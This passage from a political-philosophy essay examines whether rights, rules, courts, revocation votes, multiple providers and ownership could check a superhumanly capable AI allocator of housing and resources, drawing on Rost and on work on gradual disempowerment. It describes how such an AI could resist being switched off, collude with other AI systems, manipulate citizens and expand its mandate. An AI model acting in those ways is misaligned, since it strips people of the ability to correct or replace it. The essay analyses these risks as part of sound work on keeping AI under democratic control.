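Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, so reducing the allocator's power would matter even if nothing would remove it. Rost argues that the usual checks on power assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Each of the six designs below would work well against an allocator of ordinary ability but could fail against one far more capable than its citizens.

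Unconditional rights would entitle the cleaner to her flat and income whatever she did or said. The allocator could not lawfully punish her for criticising it, so she would have much less reason to please it. But a legal right does not prevent a system that controls the locks and the payments from locking her out or cutting off her income. A very able allocator could also get its way without breaking the letter of her rights, for example by housing its critics far apart.

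Rules that the allocator cannot change would limit what it may do to anyone. Citizens could require it to give a month's notice before moving a tenant and to treat like cases alike. But every rule needs interpreting. If the law promises "adequate" housing, someone has to decide what is adequate, and the allocator might always have a better argument than the tenant. Citizens would also need to be able to amend the rules, because otherwise any mistakes in them would be permanent.

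Courts would give the cleaner a place to contest decisions. Claimants could challenge Australia's Robodebt scheme because anyone could see what was wrong with averaging their incomes. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that no human could follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a company kept its formula for predicting reoffending secret, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it if they received warnings about its limits. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if no human could understand the method.

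Even then, a court could judge some results without following the reasoning behind them. A judge can see that the cleaner's flat is damp without understanding how the allocator assigns flats. The court would find it much harder to judge a claim that her move across the city had prevented a shortage, because it might have to rely on the allocator to learn what would have happened if she had stayed.

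Revocation would let citizens replace the allocator or switch it off, perhaps by requiring a vote every few years to renew its powers. Rost compares this to the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he did not. An allocator much more capable than its citizens could prevent them from switching it off, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that it wouldn't. Even if the allocator obeyed, citizens might be unable to use their power over it. If nobody else could run the farms, they would go hungry after switching it off, so they would need a replacement ready.

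With several providers, the cleaner could go elsewhere if one refused her, which is what Hayek wanted when he warned against a single controller of everything people need. Suppose there are five, each with a one in ten chance of wrongly refusing her. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse her only once in 100,000 cases. If all five use the same AI system, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance could be as high as one in ten. The providers could also collude. The two would-be attackers in the park fail because finding each other is risky, but AI systems that exchange messages constantly might agree on a plan very quickly. Rost's analysis covers only a single governing AI, though he thinks several systems with different objectives might check one another.

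If the cleaner owned her flat, some solar panels and a share in the machines, she could get by without any provider and refuse an offer from the allocator. But ownership depends on enforcement, so it would protect her only if someone other than the allocator upheld her title. A far more capable trader could also persuade her to sell her assets for less than they were worth. The law could forbid her to sell them, but that would take away some economic liberty.

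These designs are more useful together than separately, as long as they do not all fail at once, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Rost notes that a central bank may be hard to understand but still has to answer to a legislature, which can replace its leaders. If the system were far more capable than people, the checks would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to tell whether the system is doing its job. Rost concludes that political theory does not yet explain what it would mean to contest such a system.

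Rost judges AI by standards from democratic theory. One might object that a superhuman ruler was always going to fail them, but he replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, so the outcome was not fixed in advance. His reply is fair, but his conclusions apply to an AI that far exceeds people at almost every task of government. An allocator that was superb at logistics but poor at persuasion would be much easier to check. The safest design might therefore give the allocator no more ability than it needs to supply people well.

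### Losing control without a takeover

These checks could fail even if the allocator never seized power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a dramatic advance in AI or an openly hostile AI system. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd, while machines might not refuse. If AI replaced people in all these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want, and people would have little power to correct them.

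*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical study of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption matters for prediction, because a pause in progress would give people time to respond, but it matters less here, since we have already assumed that machines do the work.

A better reply is that power has never depended only on being useful. Kings and shareholders have often kept power because other people accepted their right to it. Citizens who did no work could likewise keep control through their votes, and well-designed machines might follow the law more faithfully than officials do. This is possible, but people would then rely almost entirely on formal checks, without the strikes and refusals that used to back those checks up.

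Voters might also give those checks away. Rost describes how an AI with a limited mandate could end up with a much larger one. Legislatures may give it new tasks because it did the earlier ones well, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between tasks are often unclear. Suppose the cleaner's city lets the allocator run housing, and it does this very well. A few years later, voters add the buses, because where people live affects how they travel, and after an epidemic they add the hospitals. Each decision could be free and sensible, but the cleaner could still end up depending on one system for everything, and nobody else would know how to do its work.
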